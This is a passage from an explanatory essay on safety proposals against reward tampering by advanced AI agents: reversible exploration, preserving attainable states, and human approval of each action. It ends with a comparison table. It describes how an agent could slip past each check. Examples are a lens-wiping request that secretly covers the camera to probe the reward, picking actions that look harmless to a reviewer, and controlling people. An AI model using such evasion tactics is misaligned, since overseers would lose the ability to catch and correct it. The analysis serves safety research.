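A designer might let an agent experiment freely as long as it can reverse the effects. The robot could then move a chair but not knock down a wall. This prevents lasting damage but still permits the camera test. The robot can hold up a sheet of paper for one step and then remove it, which leaves the room and the camera as they were, but by then it has learned that the reward followed the paper.

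To undo the experiment completely, the designer would have to restore the robot's memory and parameters along with the camera. A robot that knew this would happen would have no reason to run the test for information, because it could never use the result. But it would also forget anything useful it had learned. Resetting only the world is not enough, because the agents in the tomato garden learned to use the bucket even though every episode started afresh.

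The agent therefore still has the same reason to test, and the rule limits only what it can do with the result. The rule also prohibits much ordinary work, since a robot can't undo baking a cake or sending a message. The designer has to decide what counts as reversed. For example, straightening the camera doesn't undo the sale of a house if the owner sold it because of a false reading.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a softer version that rewards the agent for keeping its starting state within reach. Cohen objects that an advanced agent could best preserve its ability to return to that state by controlling everything that might prevent it, including people.

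### Asking permission for every action

A person could also check each action before the agent carries it out and refuse any that look dangerous. This challenges the premise that the agent loses little by running a test, because the person may block a test that looks suspicious.

Cohen thinks the check adds almost no safety against a very advanced agent. An agent that planned to take control of its reward would already have to avoid suspicion, so the check mostly selects for actions that look harmless. For example, the robot could ask to wipe its lens. The request would look sensible to the reviewer, but the cloth would briefly cover the camera, and the robot could learn from the reward it received then.

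Even so, the check may make a test less worthwhile, though this depends more on what the reviewer does after a refusal than on the refusal itself. Suppose the reviewer refuses nine attempts in ten and each refusal wastes one step. The agent then needs ten attempts on average. If it gives the proximal model a 10% probability, its break-even horizon rises from 16 steps to about 160, which is still less than three minutes at one step a second. But if the reviewer shuts the agent down for good after catching an attempt, a 90% chance of detection deters the test however likely the agent thinks the proximal model is.

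These figures depend on the reviewer recognizing tests, and the agent will look for tests she doesn't recognize. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* shows that some standard agents ignore the possibility that a person will override them, so those agents may not look for such tests. Reviewing every action is also slow, and the reviewer will have to either refuse good plans she can't understand or approve them on trust.

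The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What the designer restricts | Assumption it needs | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | How far ahead the agent counts reward | Tampering doesn't pay within the horizon, and training produces short-term goals | Planning for later results |
| Boxed myopic agent | Influence on the outside world during an episode | The room stays sealed, and models with outside interference need more memory | Acting outside the room or planning beyond one episode |
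| No learning after deployment | New information about the reward | The context contains no signs of success | Adapting to new goals and correcting old ones |
| Quantilization | How selectively the agent chooses | Corrupt options are rare and good ones common | Finding rare, excellent plans |
| Closeness to imitation | Total departure from the imitator | The imitator rules out what people would never do | Performing far better than people |
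| Reversible exploration | Actions with lasting effects | The designer can also reverse what the agent learned | Useful actions that nobody can undo |
| Approval of each action | Actions that look dangerous | The reviewer recognizes a test when she sees one | Speed, and plans the reviewer can't follow |
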